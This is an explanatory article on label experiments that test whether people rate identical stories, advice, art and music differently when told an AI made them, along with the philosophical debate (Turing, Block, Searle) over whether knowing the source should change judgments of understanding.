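# Do People Judge Identical Behavior Differently When Told It Comes from an AI?

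## How researchers separate the work from its label

Label experiments test whether people judge the same thing differently depending on who they think made it. A researcher shows two groups the same story, picture, piece of advice or account of an accident. One group is told that a person was responsible, and the other that an AI was. Since the material is identical, a reliable difference between the groups has to come from the label. Psychologists used this method to study other kinds of author long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They and computer scientists have since applied it to AI many times, with results that vary by task and often conflict.

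In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), each participant read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic. A line above the story credited it either to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing." Readers who saw Taylor's name guessed that the story took about 148 minutes to write, while those who saw Claude's guessed 6. The two groups rated the stories similarly, with 4.72 out of 7 for Taylor and 4.52 for Claude, a gap that chance could easily produce in a study of that size.

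The *label effect* is how much judgments change when the label changes but the work stays the same. The *source effect* is how much they change when the actual maker changes but the label stays the same. Todasco and Cesare could measure only the label effect because they had no human-written story for comparison.

### Blind, honest and swapped labels

Studies that use both human and AI work usually choose among three conditions. Judges see no labels in the blind condition, correct labels in the honest-label condition, and reversed labels in the swapped-label condition. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) used all three in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. They showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and asked which was better. For rewritten Wikipedia introductions, workers chose the human text 48.8% of the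 time in the blind condition, 64.8% with honest labels and 31.6% with swapped labels.

The step from 48.8% to 64.8% measures the effect of disclosure, that is, what happens when a website that used to say nothing about its authors starts telling the truth. Someone drafting a disclosure rule would want to know that, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because readers who see no label still have beliefs about the author. Todasco and Cesare also had an unlabeled group, whose members guessed a writing time of 75 minutes, about half the guess for Taylor but 12 times the guess for Claude. This group also gave the lowest ratings, 4.37, though the differences could again be due to chance. Their page had no author line at all, so it differed from the others in more than the author's identity.

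Readers in a blind test may still work out the source. The workers in Zhu and colleagues' study could not do so on the Wikipedia texts, where they guessed wrong 49.93% of the time, but participants in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) could tell expert advice from AI advice by its style. When readers can do this, their blind ratings may already include some of the label effect. A label also adds something to look at on the screen. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tracked people's eyes as they looked at portraits and found that labeled faces drew more but shorter looks than unlabeled ones.

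Researchers can avoid most of this problem by swapping the labels. Each item carries each label in turn, so whatever readers can infer from the item itself stays the same. In the Wikipedia task, preference for the human texts fell by 33 percentage points when the labels were swapped. That drop reflects two changes, because the human text lost the favored label and the competing text gained it. It is therefore not comparable to a change in the rating of a single text.

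### A worked example

Suppose readers rate an AI-written text and a human-written text on a seven-point scale, and the researcher tests each text under both labels. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Labeled AI | Labeled human |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an AI | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Written by a human | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Each row shows the label effect. The AI label lowers the AI text's score from 5.6 to 5.0 and the human text's score from 5.2 to 4.6, so the label effect is −0.6. Each column shows the source effect, with the AI text scoring 0.4 higher than the human text under either label. But when both texts are labeled correctly, the AI text scores 5.0 and the human text scores 5.2.

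The honest gap is the source effect plus the label effect (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2), and the swapped gap is the source effect minus the label effect (0.4 + 0.6 = +1.0). A researcher who has both gaps can recover the two effects, because half the sum of the gaps is the source effect and half the difference (honest minus swapped) is the label effect. The honest gap alone is not enough, since −0.2 could also come from a slightly worse text and no label effect. The table does not show whether a label effect of −0.6 is a mistake on the readers' part.

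Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, report ratings for all four combinations of source and label. Participants rated the quality of relationship advice on a five-point scale, half of it written by people and half by the language model GPT-4. The AI advice averaged 4.13 with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label; the human advice averaged 3.64 and 3.52. With accurate labels, the AI advice still led, but by only 0.27, compared with an average lead of 0.44 when both had the same label. The AI label seemed to lower ratings of the AI advice more (by 0.22) than ratings of the human advice (by 0.12). A reliable difference of this kind would be an *interaction*, meaning that the size of the label effect depends on the source, but this difference was within chance.

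A source effect found with one set of works may also not apply to others. Festor and colleagues picked the 50 human and 50 AI texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. Their table covers only those texts, and GPT-4's ordinary output might do better or worse.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert the gap between two group averages into an *effect size*, written *d*. They divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. If ratings in the invented example had a standard deviation of 1.5, the label effect would be *d* = −0.4. By convention, an effect size of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

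### Who sees which label, and who notices

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees only one label and the researcher compares groups, while in a *within-subjects* design, each participant sees every label. Within-subjects designs need far fewer people because each participant serves as their own comparison. Mitrevska and colleagues used only 30 participants, who each looked at 240 real and AI-generated faces, with either label or none. Many studies combine the two designs. For example, Festor and colleagues fixed the label for each participant but gave everyone advice drawn at random from both human and AI sources.

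When a study shows everyone every label, participants who see "AI" and "human" alternate above similar texts will soon guess what it is about. They may then rate the AI lower to be helpful or higher to look fair. Psychologists call cues that reveal a study's purpose *demand characteristics*. These are also a concern for Zhu and colleagues' results. No worker took part in more than one labeling condition for the same task, but "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" appeared side by side on the screen.

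A label's effect can also depend on what else participants think they are judging. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb host profiles as written by a person or by an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed the set contained both kinds. Results from a mixed set may therefore not apply when everything comes from an AI, or vice versa.

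Participants may also fail to notice the label. Researchers test for this with a *manipulation check*, a question near the end about who made the work. In Todasco and Cesare's study, 43 of 300 participants could not answer correctly minutes after reading the author line. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, 288 of 931 participants failed to recall their instructions, and the label effect on quality did not meet the team's strict threshold. For a second experiment, the team repeated the label on every page with an icon beside it. This time 103 of 616 participants failed the check, and a label effect of about d = 0.26 on overall quality met the threshold. The team had also dropped the unlabeled group, so the label's greater visibility may not fully explain the change, but a label that is easy to miss is an obvious possible cause of a weak effect.

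Most teams exclude participants who fail to identify their label correctly. Once people are excluded, random assignment no longer guarantees comparable groups. Festor and colleagues randomly assigned people to three conditions and ended up with 268 under the AI label, 218 under the human label and 155 with no label. Those who remained in the smallest group may have been unusually attentive. It is safer to report results with and without the exclusions, as Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) did in *Label Over Logic?*, a study on faulty arguments. They included all 505 participants in the main analysis, then repeated it with the 415 who had identified their label correctly.

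### What a null result can rule out

A study that finds no significant label effect may simply have been too small to detect one, though people often report such a result as showing that the label makes no difference. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, by convention at the 95% level. Based on Todasco and Cesare's published averages, spreads and group sizes (83 readers under the AI label, 77 under the human one), the estimated label effect is −0.20 points (d = −0.14), with an interval from about −0.64 to +0.24 points. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, a modest advantage for the AI label, or a penalty as large as the one in the invented table. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they had enough people to detect a medium effect but not a small one. A two-group study needs roughly 400 people in each group to detect a true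 effect of d = 0.2 four times out of five.

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing AI use had "no meaningful effect" on how people evaluated short stories, though it lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. The same researchers later ran 16 preregistered experiments (ones whose plans they fixed in advance) with 27,491 participants, and reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that disclosure consistently lowered ratings of creative writing. The University of Michigan's business school, Michigan Ross, gives the average drop as 6.2%. Applied to the 4.72 that Taylor's stories received, that would be about 0.29 points, which is well inside Todasco and Cesare's interval. Their null result therefore does not contradict the drop found in the 16 experiments.

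### What the labels say and what people do

A fair comparison needs labels that differ only in whether the author is a human or an AI. Comparing "a famous author" with "a program" also varies fame, and people defer to fame. Haverals and Martin (2025) had this problem in *The human-authorship halo*, where the labels contrasted the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4. They later tried the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on AI judges, so their result for human readers still rests on labels that differ in fame.

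Labels also differ in how much of the work they credit to the machine. *AI-authored* work comes from the AI alone, while *AI-assisted* work comes from a person who used AI and remains responsible for it. An average over both kinds of label would not accurately describe either, because people can respond to them differently. Nahar and colleagues showed people identical online comments under five conditions, two of them hybrids. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. Their trust in the commenter, out of 5, was 3.69 for a human, 3.39 for a human with AI assistance, 3.06 for an AI with human assistance, and 2.93 for an AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports a similar split among AI systems that review scientific papers. It found no evidence of a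 penalty when authors disclosed that AI had only assisted, but some reviewers gave lower ratings when an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Raj and colleagues, however, found that disclosing AI assistance also lowered ratings of creative writing.

Finally, a rating has no consequences for the person giving it, and what people do may not match it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants how much confidence they had in a statistical model's forecasts and in a human's, and had them choose which forecasts would determine their bonus. Most of those who expressed equal confidence in both chose the human's.

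### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

That experiment belongs to an older line of research on advice from simple statistical programs, which led to much of the present work. Across five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched the model forecast, and therefore sometimes miss, were less likely to bet on it, even though the human forecasters made larger errors. *Algorithm aversion* now means giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. Their participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people (d = 0.42). The advice was an average of many people's guesses, so both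 descriptions were true and the researchers did not have to deceive anyone. Logg and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to what participants had seen and what they were choosing between. Their participants knew nothing of the algorithm's record and compared it with other people. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants compared the model with their own judgment, and those who had not yet seen it make a mistake usually preferred the model.

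## When knowing the source should change the judgment

A label effect is a mistake only if the label gave people no good reason to change their judgment. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers guessed a far shorter writing time when they saw Claude's name on a story. This large effect was sensible, because language models write faster than people. If the same readers had counted more spelling mistakes under Claude's name in an identical text, they would have been wrong. Judgments about understanding are harder to classify. It isn't obvious that a right answer from a machine shows as much understanding as the same answer from a person, and philosophers have disagreed about it since 1950.

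### The case for ignoring the source

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to work out which is which. This setup conceals voice and body, which Turing thought irrelevant. He didn't think a machine should be penalized for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". Much like participants in the blind condition, the interrogator isn't told the source of each message, but must also try to guess it.

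The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to be sure would be to be that person. Instead, people follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks" and credit one another with thought based on behavior. Turing saw no reason to treat a machine differently.

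Turing wanted the judge to rely on follow-up questions, though, rather than a single good performance. He compared the imitation game to an oral exam, which tests whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The poet says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the poet answers that nobody wants that comparison. Each question depends on the last answer, so a candidate can't prepare for them all.

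Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Turing also did not claim that passing the game logically guarantees thought. He conceded that the game could be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to count as thinking but do it so differently from a person that it loses.

### A lookup machine and a Chinese room

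The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines that an enormous team lists and stores all those in which the second party's remarks make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer would have thought of every clever remark beforehand.

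Block also gives a more everyday example. Someone plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first on one board and second on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the opposite board. A spectator at either board sees brilliant chess, but stops crediting the player with it after learning the method, even though the moves are the same. Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already works this way, so finding out how someone produced a performance can be a good reason to think less of it.

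Block thinks a mind can be intelligent without working like a human one. If Martians behaved like people but their minds worked on other principles, he says, denying them intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out only processes like the lookup machine's, which play back somebody else's thinking. On his view, the label "AI" matters as a clue to the process, but it is a rather poor clue because it covers many kinds of program.

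One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since by one estimate Block considers, it would have to store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. In *The Mimicry Trap*, a neurobiologist's polemic against double standards toward AI, Gilestro (2026) infers from the size that any real machine that passes a demanding conversation test must be doing something other than lookup. Gilestro also notes that Llama 3.1 70B, a model made by Meta, takes up about 140 gigabytes and is 30 to 100 times smaller than its training text. It can't contain a copy of that text, so it must have extracted general patterns. This is a good argument against treating the whole model as a lookup table, but it is much weaker evidence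 that any particular answer wasn't memorized, because a model that size still has plenty of room for famous poems and old exam questions.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes a broader objection than Block's of a year later, which was about one crude method. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to those that come in, going only by their shapes. To people outside, he is answering questions about a story as well as a native speaker would, yet he doesn't understand a word of it. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program, however sophisticated, can never be enough for understanding.

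According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Gilestro defends the reply by pointing out that Broca's area, a brain region involved in grammar, doesn't understand language on its own, but people do. This is a fair warning against concluding that a whole lacks understanding because one part does, but Searle's memorizing man is meant to avoid that mistake by making the person the whole system. A defender then has to say that the man contains a second system that understands Chinese without his noticing. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second system is the good answers, and whether good answers prove understanding is what's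 in dispute.

Other critics question his assumption that symbols cannot acquire meaning from other symbols. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) collects several such replies. Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a concept such as "prime number" lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to the galaxy in the same way. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

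How much a label should matter to someone depends on whether they side with Searle or Turing. Someone convinced by Searle can conclude that an answer shows no understanding as soon as they hear that a program wrote it. A follower of Turing should give the source less weight the longer the questioning goes on.

### The label as evidence

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a label should matter to someone who hasn't settled the question in advance. Let *p* be the probability, before seeing any answer, that the author understands the subject. Let *h* be the chance of a right answer from an author who understands, and *f* the chance of a right answer from one who doesn't. After a right answer, the probability of understanding is

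*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Suppose a judge thinks a person and an AI are each 50% likely to understand a problem (*p* = 0.5), and that either would answer correctly 90% of the time if they understood it (*h* = 0.9). A person who doesn't understand would be right 20% of the time by guessing, so a correct answer raises the probability that the person understands to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. An AI that doesn't understand might be right 70% of the time because it can draw on memorized material, so the same answer raises its probability only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or 0.56. If the 20% and 70% are about right, the 26-point gap isn't prejudice, because the judge began with the same opinion of both and applied the same rule.

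These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference of this kind. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) discusses the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. A law graduate's high score usually comes with relevant experience and an ability to apply the law to new cases. GPT-4 had no legal experience, and its score might not reflect the same ability. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to use it, in ways that no person who could define it would. Similarly, a teacher who learns that a student saw the exam paper beforehand will think less of a perfect score.

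The remedy is to ask something that nobody could have memorized. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP has the better score, but it fails when given a time that isn't in its table, while EQUATION still makes a good prediction.

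In the worked example, a truly new question would reduce the AI's chance of being right without understanding from 0.7 to perhaps 0.2, the same as the person's. Both would then end at 0.82. A gap could remain if the judge started with a lower opinion of the AI, as in the last two rows below.

| Evidence and starting belief | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer the AI may have memorized; 0.5 for both | 0.82 | 0.56 |
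| One right answer to a new question; 0.5 for both | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| One right answer to a new question; 0.5 for the person, 0.2 for the AI | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Three right answers to new questions; 0.5 for the person, 0.2 for the AI | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Different starting beliefs matter less as evidence accumulates, provided that each question tests something new. The exception is a starting probability of zero, which no number of right answers can raise. Someone who accepts Searle's argument and is judging a program is roughly in that position. Whether the position is reasonable depends on the argument, which is designed so that the program's answers can't count for or against it.

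The same numbers apply to wrong answers. A person or AI that understands is wrong 0.1 of the time. Without understanding, the person is wrong 0.8 of the time but the AI only 0.3, because of its memorized material. After a wrong answer, the probability of understanding falls to 0.11 for the person and 0.25 for the AI. If memorization makes the AI's right answers weak evidence of understanding, it also makes wrong answers to the same questions weaker evidence against it. A judge who dismisses the right answers as memorized but treats each wrong one as decisive needs a further assumption, such as that an AI with real understanding would almost never give a wrong answer. If such an AI were right 0.99 of the time, a wrong answer would lower the probability to 0.03, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

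Gilestro complains that the charge of memorization is "unfalsifiable by design", because a critic can always say that something similar was in the training data, but one of Gilestro's own examples suggests otherwise. Feng and colleagues ran a system built on Google's Gemini on 700 open conjectures from a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians confirmed were correct. The team also searched the system's written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved the solutions, and acknowledged that the system might have absorbed a solution indirectly. Ruling out memorization can be laborious, but researchers can find evidence that makes it a more or less likely explanation.

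### Excusing failures and discounting successes

Psychologists distinguish *competence* from *performance*. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when a student does well only by cheating or a competent student panics and does badly. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction.

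When psychologists study people, they discount lucky successes and excuse accidental failures. Millière and Rathkopf accuse researchers who study language models of readily doing the first but seldom the second. They regard this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, one form of which is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. They cite a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

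Some excuses are harder to check. Models that do well at letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) do worse when researchers scramble the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues blamed counting, which the scrambled puzzles require and the models did badly unless they could run code. Either explanation could be right, and a determined person could explain away any failure this way. An excuse becomes convincing when researchers supply what was missing and performance recovers, as it did for Lampinen.

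Another form of anthropocentric bias is to deny that a machine is competent because it succeeds by an unfamiliar method. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model that had only memorized a huge list of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on sums outside the list. A model that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if no person adds that way. Critics may answer that human thought is the only undisputed example available, and that models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point, but they don't think a model has to work the same way to be competent.

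People can also misjudge the comparison by overrating humans. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term *anthropofabulation* for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies it to grammar tests, where researchers might expect near-perfect scores from a neural network while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. Gilestro makes a similar point about early chatbots, which were widely mocked for failing to count the r's in "strawberry". The models process text in chunks of several letters, so they don't receive the individual letters. People can't multiply 347 by 892 at a glance, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand multiplication.

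Gilestro also borrows *anthropodenial*, the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for refusing in advance to credit animals with human-like traits. The comparison with AI is only partly convincing. De Waal argued that when two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they do so for similar reasons. Language models are not related to people, and their training on human writing could also explain why they sound human. Gilestro replies that people accept octopus intelligence although octopuses split from the human line more than 600 million years ago. But that alternative explanation doesn't apply to octopuses, which have not been trained on human writing.

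### The opposite mistake

People also see minds where there are none. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block used the story to argue that human judges can wrongly reject intelligent machines that seem too mechanical and wrongly accept mindless ones that have good tricks.

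Psychologists have suggested an evolutionary reason for the second error, because mistaking a bush for a predator is far less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. Freire and colleagues think that language triggers the same habit especially strongly, because until recently people wrote nearly all fluent text. They call this *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and warn that knowing a machine wrote the text may not be enough to stop it. Better models could strengthen the illusion without giving people any better grounds for it. A critic could take this warning too far and dismiss any improvement, but Freire and colleagues accept that some attributions may be correct and want researchers to examine each capacity separately.

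In label experiments, the rating under a human label is therefore not automatically the right one. If readers see more understanding in a fluent AI answer than is there, an AI label that lowers their rating might be correcting an error. But the rating could drop by the same amount if the label had introduced an error. To tell which happened, researchers need an independent measure of what the AI can do.

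### Quality and origin

Sometimes the source is part of what people are judging. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. The AI has never met a second Alex, who is so similar to the first that talking to her instead would have left it in exactly the same state. Many people would say that the AI understands the first Alex but not the second, even though it would treat both equally well. They are not mistaken if they use "understands" to mean something that requires a shared history.

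The same goes for many things that people value besides quality. Readers may care whether a memoir's author lived through the events, or how much work went into a carving, and experiments on art have found that beliefs about authenticity and effort affect ratings. Someone taking medical advice may want to know who will answer for it if it is wrong. Knowing that the source was an AI is relevant to all of these. Nahar and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an online comment's author, and it would be odd if the author's identity didn't affect that trust.

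Many rating scales mix these questions. When asked how good a poem is, one reader may consider only the words, while another also gives credit for sincerity. A lower score under the AI label could then mean that the second reader values sincerity, or that both readers thought the rhymes were worse. Researchers can tell which by asking about the rhymes and the sincerity separately.

### How to recognize bias

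Gilestro offers a checklist of seven warning signs. Two of the most useful are that the critic applies a standard they wouldn't apply to people, and that they can't say what evidence would change their mind. Others are too broad. Gilestro is suspicious of anyone who discounts a performance because of how it came about, or because the performer had seen the material before. But a spectator would be right to discount copied chess moves, and a teacher would be right to discount scores on a leaked exam. Three narrower tests fit the experiments better.

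Bias is easiest to establish when the label changes judgments of something readers can check from the work alone, such as whether a poem rhymes, a short sum is correct or a conclusion follows from two stated premises, none of which depends on the author. Readers differ in what they can check. Someone who can't check a 40-page proof may reasonably use the source to estimate the risk of a hidden error, but doesn't need to do so for a three-line argument they can check directly.

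Judgments are also suspect when people praise a feature under one label and fault it under the other. A reader might call short sentences "restrained" when told a person wrote them and "flat" when told an AI did. The reader could answer that a person chose the effect and an AI produced it unintentionally. That is a reason to judge the author's skill differently, but not to think the sentences read differently.

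The remaining test is whether the gap persists after people see evidence that should remove it. If people rate an AI's understanding lower because it might have memorized the answer, the gap should shrink when they watch it solve problems written that morning. If the gap stays the same size, that suggests memorization wasn't the reason, though it could also be because participants initially thought the AI was unlikely to understand the subject. Researchers can check by asking participants beforehand how likely the AI is to understand the subject and how often it would be right if it didn't. They can then use Bayes's rule to calculate how large a gap each participant's estimates justify, and anything beyond that needs another explanation. Those estimates may themselves reflect prejudice, so researchers would also have to compare them with AI systems' actual performance on new problems.

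## Experiments on stories, poems, pictures and music

Most label experiments ask people to rate creative work, and the largest set concerns writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran the 16 experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* between March 2023 and June 2024. Each of the 27,491 participants read and rated a poem or a short piece of fiction, with a note crediting it to an AI or to a person. ChatGPT had written the texts in all but one experiment. The note described the human author only as "a poet" in the first experiment and usually as "a participant in a prior study" after that.

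The average drop of 6.2% corresponds to d = 0.24, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a trade article for publishers, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. The effect is consistent but small. If someone picked one reader at random from each group, the reader who saw the human label would have given the higher rating about 57% of the time, leaving ties aside. The percentage drop depends on how the scale is numbered. A fall from 5.00 to 4.69 on a 1-to-7 scale is 6.2%, but the same fall on a 0-to-6 scale would be 7.8%.

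In the last experiment, described in the paper's *Online Appendix*, the team checked whether ChatGPT's writing was so weak that the label only confirmed what readers already suspected. They used five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without any help from AI. The 1,572 readers rated a story's appeal at 4.94 when they thought a person had written it and 4.58 when they thought an AI had, a drop of about 7%. The choice of story mattered far more than the label. With the label held constant, the most popular story scored about 2.6 points higher than the least popular.

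### Two studies that found no penalty

The 16 experiments do not include the 2023 one in which Raj and colleagues found no label effect for short stories. The team left it out as a pilot because some of its texts were non-fiction, and they report that including it gives similar overall results. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because the experiment had 1,383 readers and the published test statistics imply that the AI label lowered none of the three ratings by more than about d = 0.17. The fictional stories fared no worse than the factual ones. The penalty was therefore absent or well below the later average for at least one set of texts, which were about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart and the Mona Lisa. The experiment took place within months of ChatGPT's launch, and the novelty of AI writing may have helped the stories labelled as AI, though that is a guess.

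Todasco and Cesare's null result is much weaker evidence, and it is compatible with a 6.2% drop. With about 80 readers in each group, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.24. Readers who saw Claude's name gave slightly lower average ratings for creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, but these differences could all be due to chance.

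### Attempts to remove the penalty

"We threw everything at it," Berg told Michigan Ross. The *Online Appendix* describes the attempts in detail, and the table lists the main ones, except those that presented the text as a collaboration.

| What the team varied | Readers | Change in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person writing | 1,342 and 2,753 | Larger for enjoyment of first-person poems; no reliable change for prose |
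| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2,739 and 3,510 | Smaller for aliens in the first experiment, larger for animals in the second |
| Instructions to judge artistry or objective quality | 3,590 | None detected |
| Reading an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities first | 1,526 | None detected |
| Describing the AI in human terms, for example with a name and gender | Five experiments with 864 to 1,799 each | Larger in one, none detected in four |

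In an experiment with 864 readers, an AI with a name, a gender and a picture suffered a larger penalty than one without them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006) and fitted the theory that people recoil from machines that seem too human. But the team found no sign of the larger penalty when it repeated the experiment with 909 readers, or in a third run with 908 readers and an even more human description.

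Detecting a change in an effect takes far more people than detecting the effect itself. By a rough calculation, even the experiment with 3,590 readers had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an instruction that cut the penalty in half. It would very probably have detected one that eliminated the penalty. The experiment with the articles about AI's abilities was much smaller and split its readers among four conditions, so it provides weaker evidence.

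Presenting the prizewinning stories as collaborations didn't help either. They scored 4.64 when readers thought a person had written them with an AI model, almost the same as the 4.58 for an AI alone. Being told about AI assistance hurt judgments less in Nahar and colleagues' study of online comments, perhaps because participants pictured an AI polishing a person's ideas. Readers told only that someone wrote a story using an AI model can't tell whether the person did most of the writing or typed a single request.

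In two experiments, readers rated the good and bad qualities of a text separately. Those who saw the AI label found the text less appealing but were no more torn about it than other readers. In another experiment, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the label made no detectable difference to how many did so. That was a single experiment with 864 readers, and the plain AI label had not clearly lowered appeal in it either.

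### Pictures and music

The broadest evidence on visual art comes from a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025). It pools the effect sizes of many studies and groups them by the kind of response measured.

| Kind of response | Studies | Effect sizes | Pooled effect of knowing AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory (how the work looks) | 6 | 16 | Negative, small |
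| Emotion and value | 27 | 94 | Negative, small |
| Knowledge and meaning | 26 | 49 | Negative, moderate |

All three pooled effects were significant, but the first is based on only six studies. Several effect sizes often come from the same participants, so 94 effect sizes provide much less evidence than 94 independent tests would.

The studies' results also varied by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this *heterogeneity*, and here it means the pooled figure is an average of effects that differ between situations. De Rooij found that the size of the bias varied with the viewers' age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting. These factors left considerable variation unexplained, and de Rooij concluded that the bias is probably not a built-in feature of how people respond to AI art.

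De Rooij told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies (*Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*). People in a gallery have more to look at than a picture and a caption, so online results may overstate the bias there. De Rooij planned experiments in galleries and museums and expected the first results in late 2026.

A pooled average can also be too high because null results are harder to publish. This is less of a concern for the experiments on writing, because the team preregistered them and reported all of them, including the manipulations that failed.

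The size of the penalty also depends on how researchers present the works. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, a set of experiments from 2023, the penalty was much weaker when participants did not have to compare human and AI work directly. Participants also saw human-labeled art as more creative after seeing AI-labeled art. So when people judge the two side by side, part of the gap may come from rating the human work higher than they otherwise would.

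*Defending humankind*, an influential paper by Millet and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,708 participants. According to Hedrih (2023), in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, participants saw or heard two works and were told that one was by a person and the other by an AI, although both had the same kind of maker. In the first experiment, 206 Dutch students heard two pieces of music, both by an AI, and felt less awe at the one labeled as AI-made. The later experiments gave similar results for paintings and posters. The experiments show a preference for works labeled as human-made, but because every participant compared two works, they are a poor guide to how much lower someone would rate a single AI-labeled song.

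### Do labels change what people see?

All these results come from ratings. A label might change a rating by altering the experience of looking at a picture, or it might alter only the score that someone thinks the picture deserves. Mitrevska and colleagues tried to separate these effects by recording the electrical brain activity (EEG) of 30 people as they looked at labeled and unlabeled portraits.

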